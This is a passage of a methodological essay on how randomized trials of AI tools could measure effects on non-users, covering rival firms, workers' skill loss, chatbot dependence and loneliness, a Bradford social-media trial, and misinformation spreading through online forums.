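Kim, Kim and Koning's *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the startup trial, measures every outcome at the level of the venture, according to its registration. This suits a study of firm performance, but it leaves out the effects on anyone a more productive firm might hurt.

One startup in the trial used AI for compliance checks and bid pricing, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue and four paying customers during the programme. Those customers may have been paying a competitor before, in which case some of the startup's new revenue was revenue the competitor lost.

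Suppose 20 firms share a market worth $20 million a year, so that each sells $1 million. Ten of them get an AI assistant by lottery, and each takes $200,000 of sales from a firm without one. The trial finds sales of $1.2 million in one arm and $0.8 million in the other, an advantage of 50%. The true gain to a firm with AI is 20%, total sales haven't changed, and if all 20 firms adopt the assistant, each goes back to $1 million. (These are invented numbers, and in a real market customers might gain from lower prices or better service.)

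This exaggeration was probably small in the startup trial, because the firms came from several continents and presumably competed mostly with firms outside the trial. The comparison is then about right for a founder deciding what to do, but it leaves out the rivals' losses entirely. Measuring those losses would require randomizing whole markets. In each of many towns, researchers could randomly choose to offer the workshops to none, half or all of the firms of a certain kind. They could then use tax records to track sales and closures at every such firm, including those that got no offer.

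Workers also carry effects from one employer to another. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the choice a firm faces when AI does a job better than some of its staff. Keeping those workers involved lowers output now but builds their skill through practice. A firm that expects them to leave has less reason to keep them involved, because the next employer gets part of the benefit. If the firm lets their skills decline instead, the next employer bears part of the loss, and a trial that follows only the first firm does not measure that part.

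Departures can also distort the results inside the firm. Suppose ten employees average 60 on a test without AI, and the three weakest, who score 40, then quit. The remaining seven average about 69, although nobody has learned anything. Bloom and Moore (2026) plan to examine this problem in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, using data from a large technology company that randomized AI tools among its sales and support staff in 2024 and 2025. Their outcomes include later learning and departures. Each customer dealt only with employees in one arm, so they can also measure effects on customers, who are non-users. To detect skill losses that appear outside the firm, researchers would also have to test the people who left.

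People a firm never hires are even harder to find. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, compared startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25% smaller, and the entry-level share of their staff was about 15% lower, which together imply roughly a third fewer entry-level jobs per firm. The firms were not randomly assigned to use AI, and founders who choose AI may have wanted small, senior teams anyway. The startup trial found no change in demand for labour, but it measured the roles that founders expected to advertise, over a few weeks, in firms with a median of four people.

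A trial could follow applicants as well as employees. Researchers could record everyone who applied for a junior job at the treated and control firms, then check a year later who had found work and what they had learned there. Some applicants rejected by treated firms would find jobs elsewhere, so researchers would need regional studies to determine whether there is a net loss across a whole labour market.

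### Bank branches with and without AI

A trial under way in Uganda comes close to providing what the Copilot experiment lacked. *Generative AI and the Social Fabric of Organizations* (Castro, 2026) registers an experiment at a commercial bank with 80 branches, matched in 40 pairs. In each pair, one branch gets an AI tool that helps loan officers analyse applications, and the other carries on as usual. The main outcome is how much employees interact with their peers and supervisors, including who gives support and shares knowledge. The tool was due to arrive in September 2026, and the trial runs to the end of 2027.

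Because whole branches get the tool, comparing them with other branches will capture any change in a branch's habits. The study also covers supervisors and branch managers, so it will measure an effect on non-users if they don't use the tool themselves. But if an officer loses touch with colleagues, the study can't separate the effect of her own AI use from the effect of theirs.

Some of the questions that officers ask each other waste time, so less conversation would not in itself be harmful. To find out whether it had done harm, Castro would need to know whether officers in the AI branches had learned less. Castro could test this by giving every officer the same invented loan applications to assess without the tool.

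A companion registration, Castro's *Generative AI and Productivity in the Global South* (2026), covers productivity and loan performance at the same bank. The planned data include active loans, but an applicant whom the bank wrongly refused on the tool's advice would not have one. The bank's loan records could therefore look better while some applicants did worse.

Roldan Mones (2026), in *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training*, is running a larger trial at the bank BBVA, with over 700 managers in about 300 branches in Spain and Mexico. All the managers have AI, and the trial randomly assigns three hours of training, so this is another encouragement design. It randomizes by branch because managers who work together exchange information. Roldan Mones also plans to look at whether AI makes managers' assessments of clients' risk more alike. That could affect people who never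 use AI, since a second manager would be more likely to repeat the first one's misjudgment of a client.

Trials of teams have mostly looked at what the users produce. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble worked alone or in pairs, with or without AI, and experts rated their solutions. A pair either had AI or didn't, so the experiment wasn't designed to find effects on a non-user working beside a user.

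HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026), a podcast summary, describes an experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams that looked at relations between colleagues. Employees with an assistant customized with the firm's own knowledge became more central in the networks through which people collaborate and share knowledge. This is some evidence against the worry that people with AI stop talking to their colleagues. But people's attention is limited, and Ann, who has the assistant, may now get questions that used to go to Bob. The gap between them would then include Bob's loss as well as Ann's gain. Comparing teams with AI to teams without it would show whether AI makes people talk more overall.

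### What workers can do without AI

The Ugandan trial has no results yet. The best field evidence on whether AI makes workers less skilled comes from Instacart, a grocery-delivery company whose gig workers, called shoppers, collect customers' orders in shops. The tool helped shoppers locate products and was not a chatbot. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration in Gig Work* describes it as "wayfinding" technology that uses machine learning. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that nearly 6,000 shoppers took part in the experiment.

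*AI and Worker Learning* (2024) reports that shoppers with AI tools on the platform picked items faster and had fewer refunds, but seemed to learn less from each repetition of the task. Their productivity dropped when they moved to places without the tools. They then learned faster than the others, which may have let them catch up.

As a hypothetical example of this pattern, suppose all shoppers start at 100 seconds per item. After a month, those without the tool take 90 seconds and those with it take 80. The tool is then switched off, and its former users take 96. Of that 16-second increase, 10 seconds reflect the help the tool had been giving. The other 6 seconds, the gap between the former users and the shoppers who never had the tool, are the loss of learning. If the former users reach 90 seconds two weeks later, the loss was temporary.

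The abstract attributes the faster learning afterwards to a greater capacity to learn. A simpler explanation is that people who are further behind have more left to learn, and beginners usually improve quickly. Either way, the experiment suggests that workers can miss out on practice and still learn the skill later. Finding products on a shelf is a narrow skill, though, and the same may not hold for judging a loan or reviewing a contract.

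Experiments with chatbots outside the workplace have found both losses and gains in learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several. In one, by Shen and Tamkin, professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library, and those with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards without finishing significantly faster. In another, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 SD among 211 participants, and most of the gain remained a week later. In both, people who used AI to understand the material tended to retain more than people who had it do the work. But participants chose how to use it, so this difference may partly reflect existing differences between them.

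*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* also found no sign of harm after participants lost access to the assistant, and participants with less education did slightly better than those who had never had it. The follow-up came straight after the main task and covered the same problem, so it tested memory more than the ability to do the next task alone.

Companies often end their trials before anyone can measure a loss of skill. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the online retailer Alibaba gave an assistant to some of 5,940 customer-service agents in a four-week trial that covered about 2.56 million chats. The agents were all in their first year, when people presumably learn most. The trial ended on 19 February 2024, and the next day Alibaba gave the assistant to every agent. If Alibaba had instead switched the assistant off for everyone for a few days, it could have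 compared how well the two groups had learned the job.

According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the field evidence that using AI makes people less capable without it consists of one contested observational study (the Polish colonoscopy study), a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. The Instacart experiment was randomized and also found a loss, but it tested a different kind of tool, and the loss appears to have been temporary. No workplace trial so far seems to have randomly assigned whole teams or offices to an AI assistant and then tested everyone without it.

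*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a stepped-wedge trial in which a company would give its teams a tool for checking work, one team after another in random order. Researchers would track how much practice people still got and how well they performed on their own. A second lottery would give some teams extra training, to test whether it makes up for the lost practice. As in other stepped-wedge trials, slow losses of skill would be easier to detect if a few teams never got the tool. The company would also have to test what people learned from the training, because an hour of instruction may not replace an hour of practice.

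## Trials of dependence, and of taking access away

A test without AI can show that people have lost a skill, but people can also depend on a chatbot without losing any skills. They may find it hard to give up, or turn to it instead of their friends. So far, researchers have studied this kind of dependence by randomizing individuals, in trials that either told people to use a chatbot or took one away.

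### Told to talk to a chatbot

In a four-week trial published in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day. They randomly assigned each person to type or speak to it, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition.

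The researchers couldn't detect a difference between several ways of using the chatbot. Everyone in the trial had it, so this first result doesn't show that having a chatbot is harmless.

The second result isn't causal, because the length of time people used the chatbot wasn't randomly assigned. Suppose 100 people start the month with a loneliness score of 40, and 20 of them go through a break-up in the second week. The break-up raises their loneliness to 60 and their daily chatbot use from 5 minutes to 15. These heavy users then end the month 20 points lonelier than the others, even if the chatbot had no effect on anybody. The gap would also be 20 points if the break-up had raised their loneliness to 63 and the chatbot had comforted them enough to lower it to 60.

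Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger experiment in France. They asked a randomly assigned treatment group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the control group carried on as usual. The study included 12,365 adults, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The treatment group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. However, the treatment group rated their conversations with AI as more pleasant than the control group did.

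The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. In the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. Their final sample was larger, so even an effect of about 0.04 SD would probably be statistically significant. An effect that small would move an average person past fewer than 2 in every 100 others on a loneliness scale. The harm may be larger, but we can't infer that from its statistical significance.

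It is also unclear how much of the harm came from AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that he imagines some conversations reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. But writing about one's troubles every day might have the same effect without a chatbot. A third group that kept a diary would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of writing.

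A smaller trial, *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, did include a diary group. For two weeks, 296 students in their first term at university texted a chatbot, texted another student or kept a diary. Only the students who texted another student reported lower loneliness afterwards, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. The trial gives no sign that the chatbot did harm.

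In the trial described earlier that paid ChatGPT users to stay off AI, 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues still found that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by about 0.1 SD. They think people lose contact with others when they ask AI for small things, such as a recipe, that they used to ask another person for.

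Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who couldn't face two weeks without it would have declined, so the sample is a poor guide to severe dependence. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), but adjusting for this gave similar estimates.

Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use between the groups was not statistically significant. If the records are right, the two-week break affected people's perception of their AI use more than their actual use.

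### Ten minutes with AI, then none

Another sign of dependence would be giving up sooner when working alone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 1,222 people, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. (This is not the Liu who ran the Maryland trial.) In the first two experiments, participants solved a series of fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. After 10 or 15 minutes the assistant was removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

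| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (307 people analysed) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2 (585 people analysed) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |

The large gap in the first experiment is not reliable. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by asking GPT-5. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group (3%) and 41 of the 163 in the control group (25%), probably including most of the control group's members who were worst at fractions.

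Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment by testing everyone before the AI appeared. They then excluded 41 people from each group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. The gap in skipping shrank from 9 points to 3, and a gap that small could easily be chance. They report that a third experiment, on reading comprehension with 201 people, had results in the same direction as the first. The evidence that people do worse just after losing AI is stronger than the evidence that they give up sooner.

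In the second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers skipped 13% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints skipped 5%. The researchers warn that asking for answers did not necessarily cause the extra skipping, since people who use the AI differently may also differ in other ways. The 37 people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Both groups had worked without AI throughout, so the 12-point difference presumably reflects the kind of people who chose not to use it.

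The drop in performance may also have little to do with dependence. The control group had just practised on 11 problems, while many people in the AI group had practised on none. A group with a printed answer key instead of a chatbot might have done as badly. Participants also earned the same few dollars whatever they did, so skipping a fraction problem may be weak evidence of whether they would give up on something they cared about.

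### Why these trials can't show dependence spreading

All these trials randomized individuals, most of whom had presumably never met. When a participant started or stopped using a chatbot, her friends' access stayed the same, and nobody measured what happened to those friends.

The French result suggests that a survey of participants alone could miss effects on their friends. If two friends usually have dinner together and one stays at home with a chatbot, both may eat alone. The survey counts only one dinner alone, because the other friend isn't in the study. She may then start talking to a chatbot herself, since her friend is no longer around to listen.

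Friends could also spread dependence by making heavy use seem normal. Suppose each pupil in a school uses a chatbot for 20 minutes a day of her own accord, plus half her friends' average use. If all the pupils are alike, each uses it for 40 minutes a day. Suppose a short course on working without AI cuts the 20 minutes to 10. If only one pupil takes the course, her use falls to 30 minutes, which is 10 plus half of her friends' 40. If the whole school takes it, everyone's use falls to 20 minutes, 10 plus half of 20.

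A trial that randomizes individuals would therefore find that the course saves 10 minutes, while one that randomizes schools would find that it saves 20. If friends had no influence on each other, both trials would find 10 minutes. To learn whether dependence spreads, researchers need to compare the two trials or vary the share of pupils in each school who take the course.

### A cap on social media in Bradford

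No trial seems to have taken chatbots away from whole groups of friends. The closest model is the IRL Trial ("in real life"), which will test a limit on social media with about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, a city in northern England. All the pupils will install a phone app. In half the year groups, it will limit social media to an hour a day and block it between 9pm and 7am, and in the other half it will only record use. Thirteen-year-olds in Bradford use social media for an average of three hours a day, according to Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial*, so the limit would cut a typical pupil's use by about two-thirds. After six weeks, the researchers will compare anxiety, the main outcome, between the two groups. They will also measure depression, sleep, bullying and time spent with friends and family.

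Digital Watch's *UK study tests social media restrictions on children's mental health* gives the number of schools as 30, but the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), gives 10 to 12 schools and 30 to 36 year groups. Digital Watch probably counted year groups as schools, since ten schools with three year groups each make 30 clusters. The registry entry sets a target of 4,500 pupils, slightly more than the 4,000 in the public announcements.

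The researchers had not started recruiting when they last edited the entry, on 9 July 2026. They planned to enrol the first pupils on 7 September 2026 and the last by the end of March 2027, and hoped to finish the analysis by the middle of summer 2027.

The lottery assigns year groups within each school, so every school will have at least one year group with the limit and one without. This removes differences between schools from the comparison. It also means most of a pupil's classmates share her limit, so she has less reason to fear missing out. ISRCTN lists loss of social contact and bullying of pupils left out of social events among the risks of taking part. Both would probably be worse for a pupil who had to cut back alone.

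However, the trial won't restrict whole friendship groups, because pupils have friends and siblings in other years and some pupils in the restricted years won't take part. Like other plain cluster trials, it also can't separate the effect of a pupil's own limit from the effect of her friends' limits.

The University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study* lists eight apps to be restricted, including TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube. The researchers exempted WhatsApp because many families rely on it. The compromise is sensible, but groups of friends could move their conversations, including unpleasant ones, to WhatsApp.

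Government policy could also interfere with the trial. *Social media restriction pilots* reports that the British prime minister announced a social media ban on 15 June 2026, and EconoTimes' *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children* (2026) reports that the government is preparing rules for under-16s for spring 2027. Pupils who enrol in late March would still be in the trial in May. If the rules come into force before then and work, the control pupils will lose social media too, and the trial will measure a smaller effect than it would have in the autumn.

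### Joining and quitting

Even a perfect version of the Bradford trial would measure only the effect of teenagers cutting back on social media, usually after years of use. Parents who worry about social media mostly want to know what using it did to their children. Felton argues that these are different questions, and that researchers can't answer one by reversing the sign of the estimate for the other.

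He imagines two trials. A joining trial recruits teenagers who have never used social media and randomly assigns some to start, while a quitting trial recruits daily users and randomly assigns some to stop. A girl who took up social media young may have learned to compare herself constantly with other people. Three weeks without social media may do little to break that habit, but three weeks of heavy use might be enough to create it in a boy who is new to social media. In that case, joining does a lot of harm even though quitting does only a little good.

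The same could happen with a chatbot. Suppose a pupil who has never used one would score 60 on an essay written without help. After two years of letting a chatbot write her essays, she scores 50. Researchers then block it for six weeks, and she climbs to 52, while similar pupils who keep the chatbot stay at 50. The quitting trial correctly finds that six weeks without the chatbot raise scores by 2 points. Anyone who takes this as the harm done by the chatbot is out by a factor of five. (These numbers are invented.)

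A short trial could even produce an estimate with the wrong sign. In the first week without the chatbot, the pupil may not yet have learned to plan an essay and may score 47. Researchers running a one-week trial would conclude that taking the chatbot away harms her writing, although the chatbot is the reason she writes badly.

Lost friendships may be just as slow to recover. If a pupil stopped asking her friends for help two years ago, they may have found other people to study with. Randomizing whole year groups would help, because if chatbots were blocked for hers, her friends would need somebody to ask too. But they would all still have missed two years of helping each other.

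The evidence from adults is mixed on whether long-standing users recover more slowly. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, whereas daily minutes of use made no difference. This is evidence against the idea that old habits are too ingrained to change in two weeks. However, the study did not randomize when people signed up, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways.

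Their follow-up survey fits Felton's argument better. Two weeks after people went back to AI, the two-week group was still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 SD. Only 442 of the original 625 people answered this survey, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.1. But it suggests that the effect of AI depends on what a person did before as well as on whether she is using it now, since the benefit should have faded if only current use mattered.

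Felton also points out that a trial's length can itself affect the result. The benefits of quitting could grow as old habits fade, or shrink as the novelty wears off. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the gap between the groups in time spent socializing widened by about 0.024 SD a day, or roughly 0.3 SD over the fortnight. If it kept widening at that rate for even a few more weeks, the effect would be much larger. The gap presumably levels off at some point, but a two-week trial can't show when.

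A joining trial would answer the parents' question more directly, but it needs people who have never joined. Zhao and colleagues note that people who have never used AI are getting harder to find. The best candidates may be children about to start secondary school. Felton adds that a real joining trial would encourage non-users to stay off social media rather than push them to join. For chatbots, researchers could recruit 11-year-olds who hardly use them, ask a random half of their schools to help families hold off for three years, and test everyone each summer.

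### The same trial for chatbots

A quitting trial would be much quicker. Researchers could copy the Bradford design, randomize year groups within schools, and install an app on every participant's phone. The app would block chatbots in half the year groups and only record chatbot use in the rest.

Blocking chatbots is harder than blocking social media. TikTok is one app, and a pupil needs her own account to see what her friends post there. But if one chatbot is blocked, she can use any of dozens of others, often without an account, or copy someone else's answer, which is just as useful to her.

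| Route to a chatbot | Could the trial block it? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot apps and websites on the pupil's phone | Yes, as long as she keeps the blocking app installed |
| School computers and the school network | Yes, if the school agrees |
| Assistants inside search engines and messaging apps | Often only by blocking the whole service |
| A parent's laptop or a sibling's phone | No, though pupils could report using them |
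| A friend in another year who passes on answers | No |

WhatsApp complicates the third route. The Bradford researchers exempted it for the sake of families, but it has a built-in chatbot. A chatbot trial would have to either let children keep using that chatbot or block WhatsApp and cut them off from their parents' messages.

Researchers can sometimes detect AI use that they can't block. The browser extension that Zhao and colleagues used blocked AI sites only in Chrome, but it could read a participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those on other devices. This caught people who switched to ChatGPT on their phones. The researchers would have missed anyone who switched to a different chatbot on their phone, unless that person admitted it.

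Pupils who had never used a chatbot before the trial would be especially useful because the block takes nothing away from them. If they fare differently in blocked and unblocked year groups, the likely reason is that their classmates lost access. Their friends might ask them more questions, and they might learn by answering. Researchers would need to identify these pupils before the lottery and keep the block short enough that few of them would have taken up chatbots without it. There may be only a handful in each year, and they are probably unusual teenagers, but comparing them across year groups would measure a spillover without having to vary saturation.

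To find out whether dependence itself spreads, researchers could ask a few pupils in the unblocked years to give up chatbots alone, then use the app to record everyone's chatbot use after the block ends. Suppose pupils averaged 40 minutes a day before the trial. If those who quit alone return to 40 minutes within a week while the blocked year groups settle at 25, friends are probably part of what makes the habit hard to break. If both groups settle at 25, a pupil's own habit matters more than her friends' habits.

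A fall in use isn't good in itself, so researchers should also give pupils an unaided test with problems they can skip, like the one Liu and colleagues used, and ask all pupils whom they turn to for help. The Bradford trial's six weeks would probably be long enough to show whether pupils start asking each other questions again, but they would be too short to show whether a pupil who has relied on a chatbot for two years can learn to do without it.

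## Trials in online communities, and the spread of misinformation

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a woman that papaya leaves cure dengue fever, and she believes it. If she repeats the claim in a forum for parents, other members may believe it too. If nobody corrects her, people who search for "dengue" may find the claim in the forum's archive for years. A trial could test what she believes, track what she passes on, or check whether the information the forum's members share has become less accurate.

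One of these outcomes can improve while another gets worse. In a hypothetical example, 100 members of a forum have a medical question each month. Without AI, they ask the forum, where 90 get a correct answer and 10 get a wrong one, and others can read the answers later. Then they get a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, and they stop asking the forum. Only 5 of them now believe something false, but the forum gains no new answers, so people who rely on its archive are worse off. Researchers who tested only the chatbot's users would count this as a success.

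Randomized trials of AI and misinformation have mostly tested what users believe. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-5.2, read a single message from the model, or had a conversation about an unrelated topic. The researchers measured belief before and immediately afterwards. They also asked whether participants' friends and family shared the belief, but only beforehand, because this might affect how well the conversation worked. Surveying the friends a month later would have shown whether any change in belief had spread. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) also measured participants' own beliefs, about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump a week or so earlier.

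### Who controls the switch

An experimenter who wants to vary AI between communities depends on different people for each kind of change.

| What the trial varies | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Whether a forum allows AI-written posts | Its moderators, as far as they can recognise AI text |
| Whether an AI replies to posts or checks facts | The platform, or moderators who let a bot in |
| What share of members have an assistant | Mostly the members themselves, though researchers can offer free subscriptions |

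Moderators are hard to recruit. For *Taming toxic talk* (2026), Foote, Kumar and colleagues approached the moderators of 58 Reddit communities. Four moderators were interested, three of whom ran several communities, and seven communities eventually agreed. At that rate, researchers who needed 40 forums would have to approach about 330. Moderators may also have become warier since University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum.

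Foote and colleagues invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk to a chatbot that tried to persuade them to behave better. A randomly chosen control group among the 893 participants had no conversation. Some of those who talked to the chatbot expressed remorse, but the researchers found no significant change in toxic behaviour over the following month. Toxic comments mostly hurt people other than their author, so this is one of the few trials of AI whose main outcome concerns non-users. But the trial randomized individuals, so it couldn't show whether a whole forum becomes friendlier when many of its rudest members talk to a chatbot during the same period.

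X's Community Notes feature lets users write corrections to misleading posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X also lets outsiders run AI programs that write notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), Li and Bakker built a program that wrote 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Politically neutral raters scored its notes about 10 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than human notes on the same set of posts. But raters were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the program had taken a joke literally.

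Li and Bakker explain that they couldn't randomly assign posts to human or AI writers, because people choose which posts to annotate. But they could have had their program draft notes for 1,600 posts and submit a random half, then compared how far the two sets of posts spread. The effect would be diluted, because humans would write notes on many of the posts in the other half and because X displayed only about 13% of the AI notes. Even if a displayed note cut reposts by 30%, the average cut across all the posts with AI notes would be about 4%. X could run a much stronger test by randomizing which notes it displays.

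Even that would miss effects on the people who write notes. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots write half of X's notes, and they ask whether humans will keep taking part. If volunteers give up, X may lose the people best placed to catch false claims about local events. X could test this by switching the bots off for a random set of topics or languages and counting the human notes in each.

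### Small groups with AI tools

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* is the clearest example of randomizing AI tools across whole discussion groups. It put 680 Americans into 136 groups of five, then randomly assigned 27 groups to have no AI and the rest to have one of four tools based on GPT-4o: a chatbot, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation. Each group discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income.

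All four AI tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 29 words in the chatbot groups and 19 in the control groups, which had no AI. People in all four AI groups also gave more "dislike" reactions. Those in the chatbot and conversation-starter groups rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control groups did.

The researchers conclude that AI lowered the quality of conversation even for people who didn't use it, but the evidence for this is weak. Depending on the tool, between 6% and 36% of the members with access never used it, and the paper reports no separate results for them. Participants also rated the replies they had received, which comes closer to measuring an effect on others. In a regression that adjusts for demographics, these ratings were significantly lower only in the conversation-starter groups, by 0.29 points on a five-point scale.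 The analysis appears to treat the five members of a group as independent, although they all took part in the same conversations. If 30% of the variation in ratings were between groups, the 0.29-point difference would fall just short of statistical significance.

Nobody checked whether the comments were true, although 40% of the messages to the chatbot during the discussion of oats were attempts to check facts. The researchers kept the comments, so nutritionists who don't know which groups had AI could still rate their accuracy. That would show whether AI improved or worsened the information each group shared. A new version of the experiment could give the chatbot to two members of some groups and measure what the other three come to believe.

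Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, measured the beliefs of 1,265 participants in live sessions of 10 to 28 people. Participants rated a political statement as true or false on a five-point scale, saw other responses, and could then change their rating. Control participants saw responses from three other people. Treated participants saw responses from two, plus a message from a bot that the researchers had told whether the statement was true. Ratings moved towards the truth by 0.35 points with the bot and 0.10 without it.

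Participants then chose three accounts to follow. Proma and colleagues report that people with a bot followed more accurate humans, with an average error of 1.55 points against 2.02 in the control group. However, their method may have created some of this gap. To make the comparison fair, they left out the most accurate account each person followed, which removed the bot for people who followed it but the most accurate human for control participants.

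Suppose people in both arms choose at random among humans whose errors are 1, 2 and 3 points. A control participant follows all three, and after the researchers drop the best one, the average error is 2.5. A treated participant follows the bot and two of the humans, and after the researchers drop the bot, the average error is 2. The gap of 0.5 is about as large as the one in the experiment, even though nobody in this example looked for more accurate people to follow.

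The experiment also can't show how an ordinary assistant affects a group, because this bot always had the right answer. Proma and colleagues warn that a similar bot without safeguards could spread misinformation.

### From students to parents in Bihar

The best evidence that a trial can track beliefs as they spread from one person to another comes from an experiment without AI. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India. In half the villages, chosen by lottery, students could attend four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks on recognising misinformation, with examples about health. Students in the other villages were offered four classes in conversational English, so that both groups got similar attention.

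Afterwards, students judged eight claims, including the one about papaya leaves and dengue. Students in the treated villages were 0.32 SD better at telling true claims from false ones. They were also 0.21 SD better at choosing which claims to share, but this measures what they said they would do. The researchers didn't track what students actually passed on, and only about one in nine owned a phone.

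About four months later, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students and one parent or guardian of each. The treated students still scored 0.26 SD higher than the control students on health claims. Their parents, who hadn't attended the classes, scored 0.27 SD higher than the control students' parents (95% confidence interval roughly 0.16 to 0.38).

The parents gained as much as their children, which is surprising because people usually pass on only part of what they learn. The course itself may have reached the parents, since students took home summary sheets, did homework that included family discussions, and practised talking to relatives about false claims in the last class. Parents may also have overheard their children answering the survey. The effect on parents was robust only for health claims, whereas the students also became better at judging political claims, which the classes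 never covered. This suggests that the parents picked up particular facts more than a general skill.

The classes in Bihar were also unusually intensive. The Social Science Research Council (2025) reports that they improved discernment by 35%, while video lessons in another trial improved it by 12%. People in a lighter programme may therefore learn less that they can pass on to others.

To check for spillovers between villages, Amar and colleagues noted before the lottery which villages shared a local council area with another village in the trial, since children from such villages often go to the same schools. For three of the seven outcomes, including awareness of misinformation, they found positive effects in the villages where spillovers were less likely. This is consistent with lessons spreading to nearby control villages and shrinking the measured effect, though with seven outcomes,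 some such differences could be due to chance.

Researchers could use the same design for AI by giving students in some villages a health chatbot and testing parents who don't use it. With the precision of the Bihar trial, they could reliably detect a change of about 0.15 SD in parents' beliefs, in either direction. But if the chatbot is right about 19 claims and wrong about one, parents may score better overall while a dangerous belief spreads. The researchers should therefore search the chat logs for the chatbot's mistakes and ask parents in both arms about those claims.

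### A forum of 14 million people

*Nudging Algorithms by Influencing Human Behavior* (Matias, 2020) tested messages that encouraged readers to fact-check articles in a Reddit community of 14 million people. Some of the messages also encouraged readers to vote on the articles. The worry was that Reddit's ranking algorithm would treat a burst of fact-checking as a sign of popularity and show an unreliable article to more people.

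According to Nieman Lab (2017), an experiment by Matias found that encouraging readers of r/worldnews to check facts doubled the number of comments with links and halved the articles' scores, which pushed them down the page. This presumably reduced how many people saw the articles, even among those who had never seen the message. The experiment comes close to measuring the spread of misinformation under random assignment, though Matias did not test what readers believed or whether their links were reliable.

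The experiment compared articles within one forum, so it would miss a change in how members treated every article. This would matter in a trial of an AI fact-checker. Suppose readers normally check 20% of dubious articles, and a bot then checks half of these dubious articles, chosen at random. If readers start to rely on the bot and check only 10% of the articles it skips, the comparison will overstate the bot's benefit, because the skipped articles get less scrutiny than before. To detect this drop, the experimenter needs to include forums without a bot.

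In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that appeared to belong to humans or bots. They tracked the recipients and looked for knock-on effects on other users. The awards didn't make recipients more active, but they did encourage users to communicate directly.

Slowing the spread of a false post may not change what its author posts later. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared X users whose posts had received a visible note with users whose posts had received only a proposed one. The researchers did not assign the notes at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

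### Why forums leak

No trial seems to have randomly assigned whole live forums to allow or ban AI. One difficulty is that people belong to several forums at once. The seven communities that worked with Foote and colleagues included r/india and r/unitedstatesofindia, which presumably share many members. If one allowed AI-written posts and the other banned them, many people would read both.

Members may also copy false AI-written posts into forums that ban AI, which would narrow the gap between the two kinds of forum, as in the earlier example of classes whose pupils had friends in both arms. Members who secretly paste in AI text would narrow it further. Even in the ten-minute discussions, where the rules forbade outside AI, people in the control groups suspected about 14% of the other participants of using it.

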